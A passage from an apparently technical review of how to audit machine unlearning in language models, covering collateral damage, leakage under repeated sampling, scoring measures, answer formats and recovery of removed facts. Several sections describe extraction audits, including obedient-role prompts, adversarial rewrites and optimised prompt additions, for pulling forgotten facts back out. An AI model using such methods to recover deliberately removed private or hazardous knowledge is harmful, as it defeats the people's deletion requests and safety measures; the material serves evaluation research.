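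The rule for choosing retained facts may make the test too easy. Dahal and colleagues compared the model's internal representations of retained and target questions after training with NEDS. The model gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.85 on the quarter of retained questions least similar to the targets, and 0.75 on the most similar quarter. This suggests that damage concentrates on similar facts, although part of the gap may have existed before unlearning. Only 1.6% of the pairs of retained and target questions had a cosine similarity above 0.8, so GONE contains few of the facts most at risk.

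NEDS did much worse on RWKU. Its neighbour score fell from 90.7 to 57.7, while the four other methods in that comparison stayed above 80. Dahal and colleagues attribute the drop to RWKU's neighbours, which are more entangled with the targets. That is probably part of the explanation, but the training also differed. The retained examples for RWKU came from general ability tests, so NEDS could not train on facts close to each target. NEDS also removed more of the target knowledge than the other four methods. Together, the two results show that a retention score means little unless the report also describes the neighbours.

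### How far does the damage spread?

In *PREUNLEARN*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) measured damage at three distances from the forget set. They used embeddings to sort Wikipedia passages into ten topics and built ten 50-passage forget sets from each topic. After making the model unlearn one set, they tested it on that set, on other passages about the same topic and on passages about the other nine topics.

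Su and colleagues measured perplexity, which is high when a model predicts a text poorly. If perplexity rises fivefold, the model gives each token of the text one fifth of its former probability, on a geometric average. After gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, perplexity rose by a factor of 5.20 on the forget sets, 3.80 on the same topic and 2.42 on other topics. The average damage followed this order for both models and all three unlearning methods they tested.

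The damage varied widely between methods. With NPO and UNDIAL (which trains the model on an adjusted version of its own predictions), perplexity rose by a factor of only 1.05 to 1.65, even on the forget sets. Both methods spared more of the other knowledge but had less effect on the text they were supposed to remove.

Perplexity can rise without the model losing a fact, so Su and colleagues also wrote multiple-choice questions about the passages. They ran this test only for gradient ascent on Llama, where accuracy fell by 9.3 percentage points on the forget sets, 3.6 on the same topic and 2.9 on other topics. Because the last two drops are similar and far more facts lie outside the topic than inside it, an audit limited to near neighbours could miss much of the total damage.

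#### Predicting damage before unlearning

Su and colleagues then tried to predict the damage from the texts alone. For a test set $e$ and a forget set $f$, they define the damage ratio as

$$\rho = \frac{\log(\text{perplexity on } e \text{ after} \,/\, \text{before})}{\log(\text{perplexity on } f \text{ after} \,/\, \text{before})} .$$

A ratio of 0 means no damage to the test set, and a ratio of 1 means as much damage as to the forget set. The average figures for gradient ascent above would give about 0.81 for the same topic and 0.54 for other topics. The ratio measures unintended forgetting per unit of intended forgetting, so a developer also needs to know how strong the intended forgetting will be to estimate the total damage.

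The predictors use 80 features, such as the length and variety of the texts. The strongest single feature was the distance between the average embeddings of the forget set and the test set. Damage was smaller when that distance was greater. Features that compare the two sets were more informative than features of either set alone.

To check the predictions, Su and colleagues repeatedly left out one topic, trained the predictors on the rest and predicted the damage from forget sets on the missing topic. For Llama, the best of three predictors explained 82% to 85% of the variation, depending on the unlearning method. On a tenth topic, kept out of training altogether, the best predictors explained between 58% and 87%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the best predictor was chosen after the results were known.

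The paper is less clear about how well the predictions rank the risks. It reports rank correlations of up to 0.93 for gradient ascent and 0.86 to 0.90 for UNDIAL. But in a separate comparison on Llama with the same procedure, the full predictor reached only 0.54 to 0.59 across the three methods. These lower figures are hard to reconcile with predictions that explain more than 80% of the variation, and the paper does not explain the difference. Developers have good reason not to rely on the ranking until this discrepancy is resolved.

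The predictors also have to be trained on results from earlier unlearning runs, in this case on 90 forget sets. This makes sense for a developer who handles many requests with the same model and method. For a single request, the developer can use the distance between embeddings to decide which neighbours to test first, which takes little compute.

### Losses that general benchmarks miss

If a general benchmark of 10,000 questions included all 200 neighbour questions from the paired comparison, the net loss of 10 correct answers would lower the model's average score by 0.1 percentage points. Most people would dismiss such a change as noise, especially if the model improved slightly elsewhere. A real benchmark would probably contain few or none of these questions.

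Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) looked for losses of this kind in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*. They define a knowledge hole as a sensible question whose answer is not in the forget set, and which the original model answers well but the unlearned model answers badly. To find questions near the target, they took keywords from harmful texts in the forget set and had a language model write harmless questions about them. Another model removed questions that were unclear or that the forget set could answer. A third model graded each reply from 1 to 10, where 1 usually meant the reply was incomplete or meaningless.

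None of the original models' replies to these questions received a 1, the lowest grade. After unlearning with four different methods, between 31.7% and 75.2% did. MMLU accuracy fell by at most 2.3 percentage points and rose very slightly for one method. The clearest case is RMU, where 48 of 105 replies received a 1, while accuracy fell by 1.1 points on MMLU and by 0.1 on ARC-easy, a set of school science questions. The RMU model could no longer explain coherently, for example, how virology relates to other sciences.

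Dilution is only part of the reason. MMLU asks the model to choose between given options, and a model may still favour the right one when it can no longer write a coherent answer. Ko and colleagues warn that multiple-choice tests can therefore overstate how much knowledge survives. Some general benchmarks did show damage from the other methods. LLMU, which combines gradient ascent with training on random answers, lowered accuracy on ARC-easy from 79.9% to 69.2% and also did clearly worse on MT-Bench, which grades written replies. A developer who looked at several benchmarks would have had some warning with LLMU, but almost none with RMU.

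Ko and colleagues also trained a language model to write questions that the unlearned model would fail. The training encouraged variety and rewarded valid questions that produced meaningless replies. For RMU, 74 of the 75 replies to the final questions (98.7%) received the lowest grade. Ko and colleagues had selected these questions because the unlearned model failed on them, so this figure does not estimate how often the model fails in general. But the original model's replies to the same questions averaged a grade of 7.7, which shows that the failures are real and that an ordinary benchmark would be unlikely to find them.

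The holes were hard to repair. Ko and colleagues fine-tuned the LLMU model on the failed questions while keeping its replies close to those of the original model. Afterwards, none of the replies to questions near the target received the lowest grade, but the share of replies to harmful questions that a classifier flagged as harmful rose from zero to 90%. They also added some of the failed questions to the retained data and repeated the unlearning. The share of lowest grades near the target went from 38.5% to 8.1% after one round, 65.2% after two and 27.6% after three, and the search found new holes each time. An auditor therefore needs new questions after every repair, because good answers to the old ones may only show that the developer trained on them.

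### When both sets state the same fact

To run a neighbour audit, the auditor must be able to tell which facts should stay. This is difficult when the same fact appears in both the forget set and the retain set, like Bergen in the newspaper interview. A forget test that includes such a fact penalises the model for knowledge that a retrained reference model would also have.

Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *From Chaos to Clarity*, address this with a tool called LUCID. It extracts facts from the forget and retain sets as (subject, relation, object) triples and deletes from the forget test every fact that occurs in both. A language model then writes questions about each remaining fact. On MUSE, LUCID deleted 31.7% of the facts in the news articles and 33.7% of those in the Harry Potter novels. About 70,000 questions remained for the news and 112,000 for the novels.

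On the news data, removing the overlap cut the number of test questions by 45% but the number of remembered answers by 71% to 73%, depending on the unlearning method. With task vectors, one of the methods, the model gave the expected answer to about 24% of the removed questions and 7% of those that remained. Including the overlap raised average ROUGE scores by 20% to 26%, so the unlearned models appeared to remember considerably more than they should.

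MUSE's own questions have the same problem. Jiang and colleagues matched them to the extracted facts by checking whether a fact's subject and object both appeared. For the novels, the questions matched 2,922 facts, but only 473 were left after LUCID removed the overlap. The matching is loose, since two names can occur in a question about something else, but the drop suggests that many of MUSE's questions about the novels test facts that the fan encyclopedia also contains.

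LUCID deletes a fact only if all three parts match exactly. It would keep (Lena Orvik, born in, Bergen) in the forget test if the retain set had (Lena Orvik, birthplace, Bergen). The extraction also makes mistakes, as a manual check found that 76% of the facts from the news and 61% of those from the novels were accurate. Some overlap therefore remains in the test, and LUCID may also delete facts that only look the same out of context.

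When a request is to delete documents, the facts that LUCID removes from the forget test belong in the neighbour audit, because the model should still know them. There are 7,851 such facts in the news data. LUCID currently doesn't add them to a neighbour audit, because Jiang and colleagues leave tests of retained knowledge to future work. Orvik's request, however, is to delete a fact, so the question about her birthplace has to stay in the forget test even though the interview also answers it.

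## Does the fact still appear in what the model writes?

If an auditor asks the unlearned model where Lena Orvik was born and it answers "Oslo", the next user may still get "Bergen". Most unlearning benchmarks use greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs the most probable token, so the same question gets the same answer every time. Chat systems usually draw each token at random according to the model's probabilities. If "Oslo" has a probability of 60% and "Bergen" 1%, a greedy test never shows "Bergen", but about one in a hundred users who ask such a chat system the question will see it.

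In a generation audit, the auditor draws many replies to each question. If each reply leaks the fact with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $k$ replies leaks it is $1-(1-p)^k$. For $p = 0.01$ and $k = 128$, this is about 0.72. The chance is the same whether one user asks 128 times or 128 users ask once each.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, extend this to graded scores. They give each reply a score $S$ between 0 and 1 for how much it reveals, and define

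$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(S_1, \dots, S_k)\right],$$

the expected score of the worst of $k$ replies. With yes-or-no scoring and a single question, this is the formula above. For a benchmark, they average over the questions.

To estimate leak@k, they generate $n = 200$ replies per question and consider every way of choosing $k$ of them. If $c$ of the replies leak, the share of choices that contain at least one leak is

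$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k} .$$

This is correct on average and less noisy than drawing $k$ replies once, but it is still imprecise for a single question that rarely leaks. With $k = 128$, 0, 1 or 2 leaks among the 200 replies give estimates of 0, 0.64 and 0.87. A question with a true leak rate of 1% shows no leaks in about 13% of such audits, so a result of zero should be reported with a confidence limit.

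### What repeated sampling found

On TOFU, Reisizadeh and colleagues removed 20 of the 200 invented authors from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and asked 400 questions about them. They checked automatically whether each reply implied the correct answer. The table shows leak@k for some of the methods when replies are sampled at the model's own probabilities. GradDiff combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on retained text, BLUR-NPO treats forgetting and retention as nested optimization problems, and RULE is the paper's own method.

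| Model | $k=1$ | $k=8$ | $k=128$ | Growth rate $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 | 0.359 |
| Retrained reference | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 | 0.155 |
| GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.835 | 0.293 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 | 0.223 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.552 | 0.135 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.204 | 0.602 | 0.141 |
| RULE with GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 | 0.006 |

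The retrained reference was not trained on the 20 authors, yet its score reaches 0.622 after 128 replies, presumably because many answers are guessable and the check is sometimes wrong. GradDiff and NPO leak clearly more than the reference, which is good evidence that they leave some of the knowledge in place. BLUR-NPO and LoUK leak less than the reference at every $k$, so their rising scores don't show that any knowledge remains. This comparison complicates Reisizadeh and colleagues' conclusion that almost all existing methods fail to make a model forget.

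RULE samples 20 replies to each forget question, puts any that leak the fact into the forget set, and unlearns again. It runs this cycle three times. It identifies leaks with the same kind of check that later grades the model, which probably inflates its score. A result far below the reference can also reveal the fact. If a model names every large Norwegian city except Bergen as Orvik's possible birthplace, a patient user can work out the answer from the omission.

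The average leak rate per reply doesn't show most of this, because two changes nearly cancel out. When replies were sampled, the questions on which NPO had not leaked under greedy decoding leaked in 10.7% of replies, while the questions on which it had leaked did so in only 62.4%. The overall rate therefore rose only slightly, from 19.0% of questions under greedy decoding to 20.5% of sampled replies.

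#### How fast does leakage grow?

Reisizadeh and colleagues fit the curve

$$L_k = 1 - (1 - L_1)\,k^{-\gamma},$$

where $L_k$ is leak@k. Each doubling of the number of replies multiplies the remaining distance to 1 by $2^{-\gamma}$, which is 0.78 for the original model and 0.90 for the reference. This is far slower than the formula for a single question would suggest. If every question leaked at the reference's average rate of 0.169, the score would be about 0.95 after 16 replies, but the measured value was 0.447. Some questions leak readily and others almost never, so an auditor can't put an average rate into $1-(1-p)^k$.

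The curve fits some methods better than others. For LoUK, it gives leakage of 0.29 at $k = 8$ and 0.52 at $k = 128$, while the measured values were 0.20 and 0.60. LoUK's leakage starts below the curve and grows faster, so extrapolating to thousands of replies would be risky.

#### Sampling settings

The results depend on temperature, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities, and top-p, which keeps only the most probable tokens needed to reach a total probability of $p$. On TOFU, leakage barely grew with $k$ when top-p was 0.2, even at a temperature of 1, but it did grow when top-p was 1 and the temperature was only 0.2.

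Suppose "Oslo" has a probability of 40%, "Bergen" 30%, and every other city very little. A top-p of 0.2 keeps only "Oslo", so no number of samples will produce "Bergen". A temperature of 0.2 raises each probability to the fifth power and rescales the results, which still leaves "Bergen" in about 19% of replies. So testing at a low top-p is close to testing with greedy decoding. An auditor should use the settings of the deployed product, or unrestricted sampling if people can download the model and choose the settings themselves.

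#### News articles and hazardous knowledge

For MUSE's news articles, Reisizadeh and colleagues used 100 questions with short keyword answers and scored replies by word overlap. NPO's score rose from 0.23 for one reply to 0.94 for 128, close to the original model's 0.97. RULE did best at 0.68, but its average score on retained questions was 0.20, compared with 0.32 for the original model. Guessing can raise scores here too. Within 64 replies, even the retrained model gave the correct number, 669, for the bus route that will replace route 666 to Hel in Poland.

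On WMDP's biology questions, the model unlearned with RMU chose the right option more often as $k$ grew. This is weak evidence of knowledge, because a model that picks among four letters at random has a 90% chance of hitting the right one at least once in eight tries. Replies written without options are better evidence, and a judge model also found more leakage in the RMU model's replies as $k$ grew. The NPO model's accuracy stayed at 26% throughout, and the judge found no leaks in its free replies, but those replies were mostly gibberish.

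### How should a free answer be scored?

Taking the worst of many replies also amplifies scoring errors. If a scorer wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies and its errors are independent, a model that never leaks still has a leak@128 of 0.72.

The table shows four possible replies to "Where was Lena Orvik born?". The reference answer is "Lena Orvik was born in Bergen". Word overlap is ROUGE-L recall, the measure RWKU uses.

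| Reply | Word overlap | Implies the reference answer | Reveals Bergen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lena Orvik was born in Oslo. | 0.83 | No | No |
| Orvik is a native of Bergen. | 0.33 | Yes | Yes |
| I can't confirm that Lena Orvik was born in Bergen. | 1.00 | No | Yes |
| She was born in the same city as Edvard Grieg. | 0.50 | No | Yes |

**Word overlap** depends more on the sentence pattern than on the fact. The harmless reply "Oslo" scores 0.83, while the correct paraphrase scores 0.33. Reisizadeh and colleagues report a real case from TOFU in which a model said that an author of historical fiction writes fantasy and still scored 0.8. Shortening the reference to "Bergen" fixes the first two rows, but any denial that names the city would still score 1.

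Whether a denial reveals the fact depends on the question. In the table, the user never mentioned Bergen, so the reply reveals the city. If the user had asked "Was Lena Orvik born in Bergen?", the same reply would only repeat the city named in the question. A scorer needs the question to tell these cases apart.

**The probability of the true answer** can be measured without generating text. *Opt-Out* (2024) describes the usual version, which raises the probability of the whole reference answer to the power $1/|a|$, where $|a|$ is the answer's length in tokens. Suppose each of the six words in the reference is one token, and the model gives the first five a probability of 0.95 each and "Bergen" a probability of 0.001. The score is $(0.95^5 \times 0.001)^{1/6} \approx 0.30$, high enough to suggest substantial memory of the fact, even though the model would complete the sentence with "Bergen"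 only once in a thousand times. Conversely, a model trained to avoid this exact sentence can score very low and still write "Orvik is a native of Bergen".

The truth ratio, another TOFU measure, depends less on wording. It divides the average probability of several wrong answers by the probability of a paraphrase of the right one.

**Extraction strength** usually measures how much of the reference answer the model completes word for word after reading the beginning. If the model needs the first five words of a six-word answer before it adds "Bergen", it scores one sixth, or about 0.17. It has still produced the only word Orvik wanted removed, even though the low score suggests near-complete forgetting. *EvoMU* (2026) instead defines extraction strength as the length-adjusted likelihood of the true answer under prompts designed to extract it, so two papers can use the same name for different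 measures.

**Entailment checks** use a model trained to decide whether one text implies another. They handle the first two rows of the table correctly but miss the denial. They also miss the composer row unless the entailment model has learned where Grieg was born. Long reference answers cause more misses. For example, "She was born in Bergen" does not imply "Lena Orvik was born in Bergen to a family of shipbuilders", so a strict check would record no leak.

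**A judge model** is a language model that grades the reply, given the question, the correct answer and grading instructions. It can recognise the composer as a clue, but its verdict depends on the instructions. For WMDP, Reisizadeh and colleagues used a three-point scale whose middle grade was for relevant knowledge that does not directly support the correct answer. On that scale, "I don't know where she was born, but she is a Norwegian novelist" could count as a partial leak even if the model being tested was meant to retain her nationality and profession.

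To check how much the scorer matters, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, applied 12 unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and graded its answers to WMDP questions with two entailment models and a judge model. The three scorers ranked the methods similarly but gave different amounts of leakage. For ELM, the leakiest method, the entailment models gave 0.38 and 0.40 and the judge gave 0.31. The original model scored 0.70, 0.72 and 0.62 on the same three scorers, in that order. An auditor therefore needs to grade the unlearned model, the original model and the retrained reference with the same scorer, and shouldn't compare scores from papers that used different scorers.

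#### Scores that work on average

Researchers can also compare the measures by how well they separate models that learned the forget set from models that didn't. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) did this with 30 models of each type. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, the truth ratio scored 0.947, extraction strength 0.891 and the probability of the true answer 0.816. The truth ratio and extraction strength stayed stable when the researchers rounded the models' weights. But when they trained the unlearned models a little further, the truth ratio held up much worse, scoring 0.234 for stability compared with 0.770 for extraction strength. *OpenUnlearning* (2025), which used more than 450 models, also found extraction strength the most reliable overall and rated probability and word overlap as moderate.

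These results are compatible with the errors above. If a measure's errors affect two groups of models alike, it can separate the groups across hundreds of questions and still misjudge a single fact such as Orvik's birthplace. Probability, word overlap and extraction strength remain in common use, for example in *Cascade* (Yu, Duan and colleagues, 2026), but for a request about a single fact, the auditor should also read the model's replies.

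### Does the answer format change the verdict?

Multiple choice avoids most of these scoring problems because the auditor only compares letters, but must then work out what the chosen letter means.

In tests by Fan and colleagues, NPO and RMU lowered accuracy on the four-option WMDP questions to 28% and 27%, close to guessing. Their open answers differed more, with an entailment score of 0.02 for NPO and 0.16 for RMU. NPO made all four answer letters similarly improbable, and its most probable tokens belonged to malformed text. RMU's probabilities stayed closer to the original model's, but the ranking of the four options changed.

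By contrast, methods that train a model to refuse generally did worse than the others on multiple choice, but some leaked little in open answers. IDK+AP, which trains the model to say "I don't know" to questions about the facts it should forget and to answer other questions normally, had an entailment score of only 0.07. A model trained to refuse can withhold a fact in conversation but still pick it from a list of options that doesn't allow refusal.

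A multiple-choice question can be scored in more than one way. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between choosing the most probable letter and choosing the option whose text has the highest average log-probability per token. A model may have lost the link between the letter B and the right answer, "Bergen", but still give the text "Bergen" the highest average log-probability.

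They also compared three ways of testing whether a short added string could bring out the correct answer to 100 questions from each WMDP subject:

- When the correct letter only had to beat the other three, RMU and NPO looked slightly better than the original model.
- When the correct letter had to beat every other token in the vocabulary, both methods looked much better than the original.
- When the model had to write out the answer, RMU lowered the success rate in biology and cybersecurity, but NPO tended to raise it above the original model's.

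So the ranking of the two methods depends on the format. Feng and colleagues recommend reporting leakage for each format side by side, which makes it harder for a developer to choose the most favourable format.

*Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) found similar differences between written question types. Models made more errors on the forgotten claims in true-or-false questions and in assertion–reason questions, which also require judging whether one statement explains another, than in multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank questions. The paper treats the higher error rates as evidence of stronger forgetting, but they don't always mean that. A model that knows nothing gets about half of true-or-false questions wrong, so an error rate well above half would mean that the model still distinguishes true claims from false ones and has learned to give the wrong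 answer.

Damage to retained claims appeared greatest on fill-in-the-blank questions and least on multiple-choice questions. An audit that uses multiple-choice questions for the neighbours and true-or-false questions for the target would therefore tend to make a method look better at both preserving the neighbours and forgetting the target. Errors on the forgotten claims dropped sharply when the questions were reworded.

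### Refusals, invented answers and broken text

A reply that does not contain "Bergen" may be a refusal, an invented answer or unreadable text. All three score zero for leakage, but they provide different evidence about whether the fact has been removed.

A refusal shows only that the model declined to answer. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) found that IDK+AP made a model refuse many open questions from WMDP while its multiple-choice accuracy stayed high, which means the model still had much of the knowledge. They also asked again after each refusal to see whether the model would refuse again. A model trained with RMU and then taught to say "I don't know" refused 63.41% of questions at first, but only 26.17% in both rounds.

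That drop shows that the refusals were unstable. It doesn't show that the knowledge came back, because the follow-up question asked only for "yes" or "no", and a model could contradict its earlier claim of ignorance without stating any fact. To test whether the model can still give the answer, the auditor has to ask for it.

Choosing "I don't know" from a list can be even less informative. Reisizadeh and colleagues added that option to WMDP's biology questions, and the model trained with NPO chose it 94.2% of the time, compared with 12.4% for the original model. They take this as a sign of excessive forgetting, because the model avoids the four real answers. As a control, Gu and colleagues replaced the last option with an irrelevant sentence about the weather in California, and models trained with NPO and similar methods chose it nearly as often as "I don't know". When the extra option was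 placed at random, the NPO model chose "I don't know" 19.24% of the time and the irrelevant sentence 17.65%, both close to the 20% expected by chance.

The control suggests that these models had merely learned to prefer the last position. That doesn't fully explain the 94.2%, because Reisizadeh and colleagues ranked the options by the probability of their text instead of their letters. A stock phrase such as "Sorry, I don't know the answer" may be more probable than a technical term. Scoring the weather sentence the same way would show whether the option's meaning had any effect.

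Automatic refusal detectors also make mistakes. Gu and colleagues used one that looks for phrases such as "I don't know" and single words such as "sorry" or "unclear". Judged against a judge model's labels for 4,000 replies, it found 90.6% of the refusals, but about one in eight of the replies it flagged was not a refusal. Such a detector would flag "It is unclear why Orvik left Bergen, where she was born" as a refusal, even though it reveals her birthplace. The auditor should therefore check for leaks before counting refusals.

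An invented answer is closer to what removal should produce. The retrained reference was not trained on Orvik's birthplace, so it will make up a city unless it has been trained to say it doesn't know. Gu and colleagues count invention as a failure because it misleads users, especially about medicines and other matters of safety. That standard is right for a product, but a model can also invent an answer when it has truly lost the fact. A test of removal should therefore compare the unlearned model's wrong answers with the reference's. If the reference's answers are spread over ten cities and the unlearned model answers "Oslo" every time, the method may have taught the model a replacement without removing the original fact.

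Broken text is the weakest evidence of the three. When asked to answer a WMDP question in its own words, Fan and colleagues' NPO model kept repeating a username. The reply leaks nothing, but the model may still have the knowledge and be unable to write properly in that context. It is also far from the retrained reference, which would have written a readable wrong answer. The damage can reach beyond the forget set. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) found that an unlearned model's replies contained more blanks, more fragments of option lists and more fabricated titles, roles and plots than the original model's.

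Readability needs a separate label from correctness. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) asked human raters to mark a reply as gibberish only if they could not follow it as language, and to accept a readable reply even if it was wrong or a refusal. It also told them to choose gibberish when the correct answer appeared in text that was very hard to understand. That rule makes sense for judging quality, but in a leak audit it would hide a garbled reply that contains "Bergen".

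Suppose the auditor draws 200 replies to the question about Orvik's birthplace. Of these, 150 are gibberish that doesn't mention the correct city, 30 are refusals, 15 name another city and 5 give the correct answer, "Bergen". The leak rate is 2.5% of all replies but 10% of the 50 readable ones. If a developer later repairs the model's writing without changing the facts it has stored, the leak rate that users see could rise towards 10%.

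## Can the fact be recovered by asking differently?

Drawing 200 replies to "Where was Lena Orvik born?" tests only one question. Someone who wants to know her birthplace can also reword the question, ask it in Norwegian, or ask which composer comes from the same city. An extraction audit by questioning tries such variations without changing the model. It shows what people can extract through an ordinary chat window, whereas tests that retrain a model or read its internal states require access to the weights.

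### Six questions about one birthplace

| Type | Question | What the model must know besides the birthplace |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Which city is Lena Orvik's birthplace? | Nothing |
| Fill-in-the-blank | Lena Orvik was born in the city of ____. | Nothing |
| Another language | Hvor ble Lena Orvik født? | Norwegian |
| Another name for the subject | Where was the author of *The Ferry Clerk* born? | That she wrote the book |
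| Reversed relation | Which novelists were born in Bergen? | The way back from the city to her name |
| Two steps | Which composer was born in the same city as Lena Orvik? | That Edvard Grieg was born in Bergen |

A model can fail the harder questions without having forgotten the birthplace. If it learned the fact from a sentence that begins with Orvik's name, it may never have been able to name her when asked about Bergen. The auditor should therefore drop any question that the original model can't answer, as in a neighbour audit. Even then, if the model lists Bergen's novelists and omits Orvik, that is only weak evidence of forgetting, because the city has other novelists.

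After unlearning, the auditor also has to ask separately about the extra knowledge that the two-step question requires. If the model no longer knows where Grieg was born, unlearning has damaged a neighbouring fact, and the model's failure on the two-step question is not evidence that it has forgotten the fact about Orvik.

### Rewording and added context

Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025) built the UGBench benchmark around most of these question types in *Erasing Without Remembering*. They argue that a model made to forget that Prince William is the son of Prince Charles should also fail when the question is reworded, uses Charles's full name, or asks who William's father is. It should also be unable to give the birthday of "Prince Charles's son", since that requires first identifying the son as William.

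They applied thirteen methods to language models with 1.3 and 7 billion parameters. The paraphrases cover TOFU and a set of Harry Potter questions. For the other types they used ZsRE, with forget sets of 96 reversed questions, 73 that use a different name for the subject, and 259 that add a further step. The methods consistently generalised badly. The models forgot the wording used in training but could still produce paraphrased versions of the answers.

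The birthday question is a good test because a date is hard to guess. But a model might fail it because unlearning also removed William's birthday, which the model was supposed to keep. Asking for William's birthday by name would show whether this happened.

In *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested six unlearning methods on three benchmarks with five kinds of prompt-based audit. The audits leave the question more or less intact and change the text around it. One tells the model to play a fully obedient assistant, and another puts related questions and answers before the target question. The others hide keywords or use optimisation to find an addition to the prompt that makes an answer more likely.

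The table gives word-overlap scores for some of the models. The last row shows a public Llama-2 model that its developers trained to forget Harry Potter.

| Model and method | Before unlearning | Plain question | Obedient role | Related examples | Optimised text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWKU, 30 people, trained to refuse | 0.794 | 0.456 | 0.805 | 0.804 | 0.399 |
| RWKU, 30 people, gradient ascent | 0.794 | 0.274 | 0.157 | 0.024 | 0.405 |
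| RWKU, 30 people, NPO | 0.794 | 0.869 | 0.861 | 0.812 | 0.746 |
| TOFU, 10 authors, trained to refuse | 0.732 | 0.212 | 0.243 | 0.281 | 0.212 |
| TOFU, 10 authors, NPO | 0.732 | 0.264 | 0.268 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Harry Potter | 0.973 | 0.568 | 0.779 | 0.770 | 0.560 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that knowledge remains in the models after unlearning. The first row strongly supports this. The model trained to refuse lost almost half its score on plain questions, and changing the role restored the score in full, as we would expect if the training had suppressed the knowledge.

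The other rows are less uniform. On RWKU, NPO scored higher on plain questions than the original model, so this run apparently removed nothing for an audit to recover. Gradient ascent lowered the score, but the obedient role and the related examples lowered it further, perhaps because the longer prompts confused a damaged model. On TOFU, no prompt in the table brought the score close to 0.732.

The samples are also small, with 80 questions for the ten TOFU authors and 35 for Harry Potter. Chen and colleagues kept only the Harry Potter questions that the original and unlearned models had answered differently. This selection helps explain the original model's very high score and makes the gap between the two models look larger than it would on an ordinary set of questions.

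### Adversarial prompts

Some users try to get around a model's training, for example by claiming special authority, inventing a scenario or asking the model to complete a half-finished text. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft tested eight types of such adversarial prompts on TOFU, using a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (November 2026) presented the study as showing that information can seem forgotten but still be recoverable.

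The experiment used NPO, RMU and two variants of NPO, SimNPO and AltPO, to remove two authors, about whom TOFU has 40 questions. A second language model wrote the adversarial prompts and rewrote those that failed. A judge model then scored each reply for leakage from 0 to 1, and any score above 0.2 counted as a recovery.

| Method | Forget quality | Recovery, all eight types | Recovery, "direct" type |
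|---|---|---|---|
| None | not reported | 87.5% | not reported |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% | 82.5% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% | 80.0% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% | 80.0% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% | 77.5% |

Forget quality is TOFU's main score for forgetting. It is the p-value of a test that compares the unlearned model's truth ratios with those of the retrained reference, so a value near 1 means the test found no evidence of a difference. With 40 questions per model, the test can miss a sizable difference in truth ratios.

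At first sight, unlearning seems to have done very little to stop a determined user, and some of the replies support this. For example, when the NPO model described how one author's parents had shaped his style, it reproduced the reference answer, a long sentence, word for word, which no model would do by guessing.

The last column complicates the comparison between plain and adversarial questions. "Direct" prompts do little more than ask for a full factual answer, yet they worked about as well as the average adversarial prompt. Gupta and colleagues do not report how the judge scores replies to the unaltered questions. The gap they describe may therefore come mainly from using two different measures, one based on the probabilities of prepared answers and the other on written replies. If so, the unaltered questions might have produced many of the same answers.

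The judge also makes mistakes. One author's father was a florist and his or her mother was a game developer. The SimNPO model's reply described them as an architect and a journalist, yet the judge gave it a leakage score of 0.739. A human annotator checked ten replies and agreed with the judge on seven. The judge had counted two of the four replies the annotator considered harmless as recoveries, and had missed a real disclosure that scored 0.190, just under the threshold.

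Gupta and colleagues chose the ten replies to cover different cases, so nobody can calculate an error rate from them. To support the judge's reliability, they report a correlation of 0.924 between its scores and word overlap across all 1,280 replies. But the false reply about the parents would also score high on word overlap because of its sentence pattern. Rewriting failed prompts gives the judge more chances to flag a harmless reply, much as repeated sampling does.

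Leakage scores for the same question and prompt type correlated weakly or not at all between methods, with coefficients from −0.022 to 0.290. If most recoveries came from easily guessed questions, the same questions should have leaked under every method, and the correlations should have been higher. But random errors by the judge would also lower the correlations, so they are only partial evidence against guessing.

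### Other languages and scripts

Gupta and colleagues also translated the 40 questions into German, French, Spanish, Hindi, Chinese, Arabic and Japanese, without adding adversarial text. Only 33 of 1,116 replies (about 3%) counted as leaks. They used a different measure, word overlap above 0.3, and they caution against comparing this rate directly with the adversarial results.

The low figure is weak evidence that the facts are inaccessible in these languages. The study gives no multilingual score for the original model, which learned the facts in English and may have been unable to state them in Arabic even before unlearning. Word overlap is also a poor measure across scripts. If the reference answers stayed in English, a correct reply in Hindi would share no words with them and score zero. The three languages with no leaks were Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, none of which uses the Latin script.

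German had the most leaks, with four out of 40 questions for each of the four methods. Such different methods are unlikely to leave exactly the same amount of knowledge behind, so the matching counts may come from the questions themselves, for instance where the answer repeats an author's name.

In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) focused on language. They used translations of TOFU into Chinese, Hindi, Italian and Spanish, and versions of the Chinese and Hindi text in Latin letters. Bilingual reviewers checked 400 examples of each version and accepted between 93% and 99%, so bad translations are unlikely to explain large differences.

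Lizzo and Heck unlearned 20 authors in one language and tested the model in the others. They used UNLEARN, which finds and removes the directions in the weights that a task depends on. A model passed if its forget quality was above 0.1, and UNLEARN was the only one of seven methods that passed in English.

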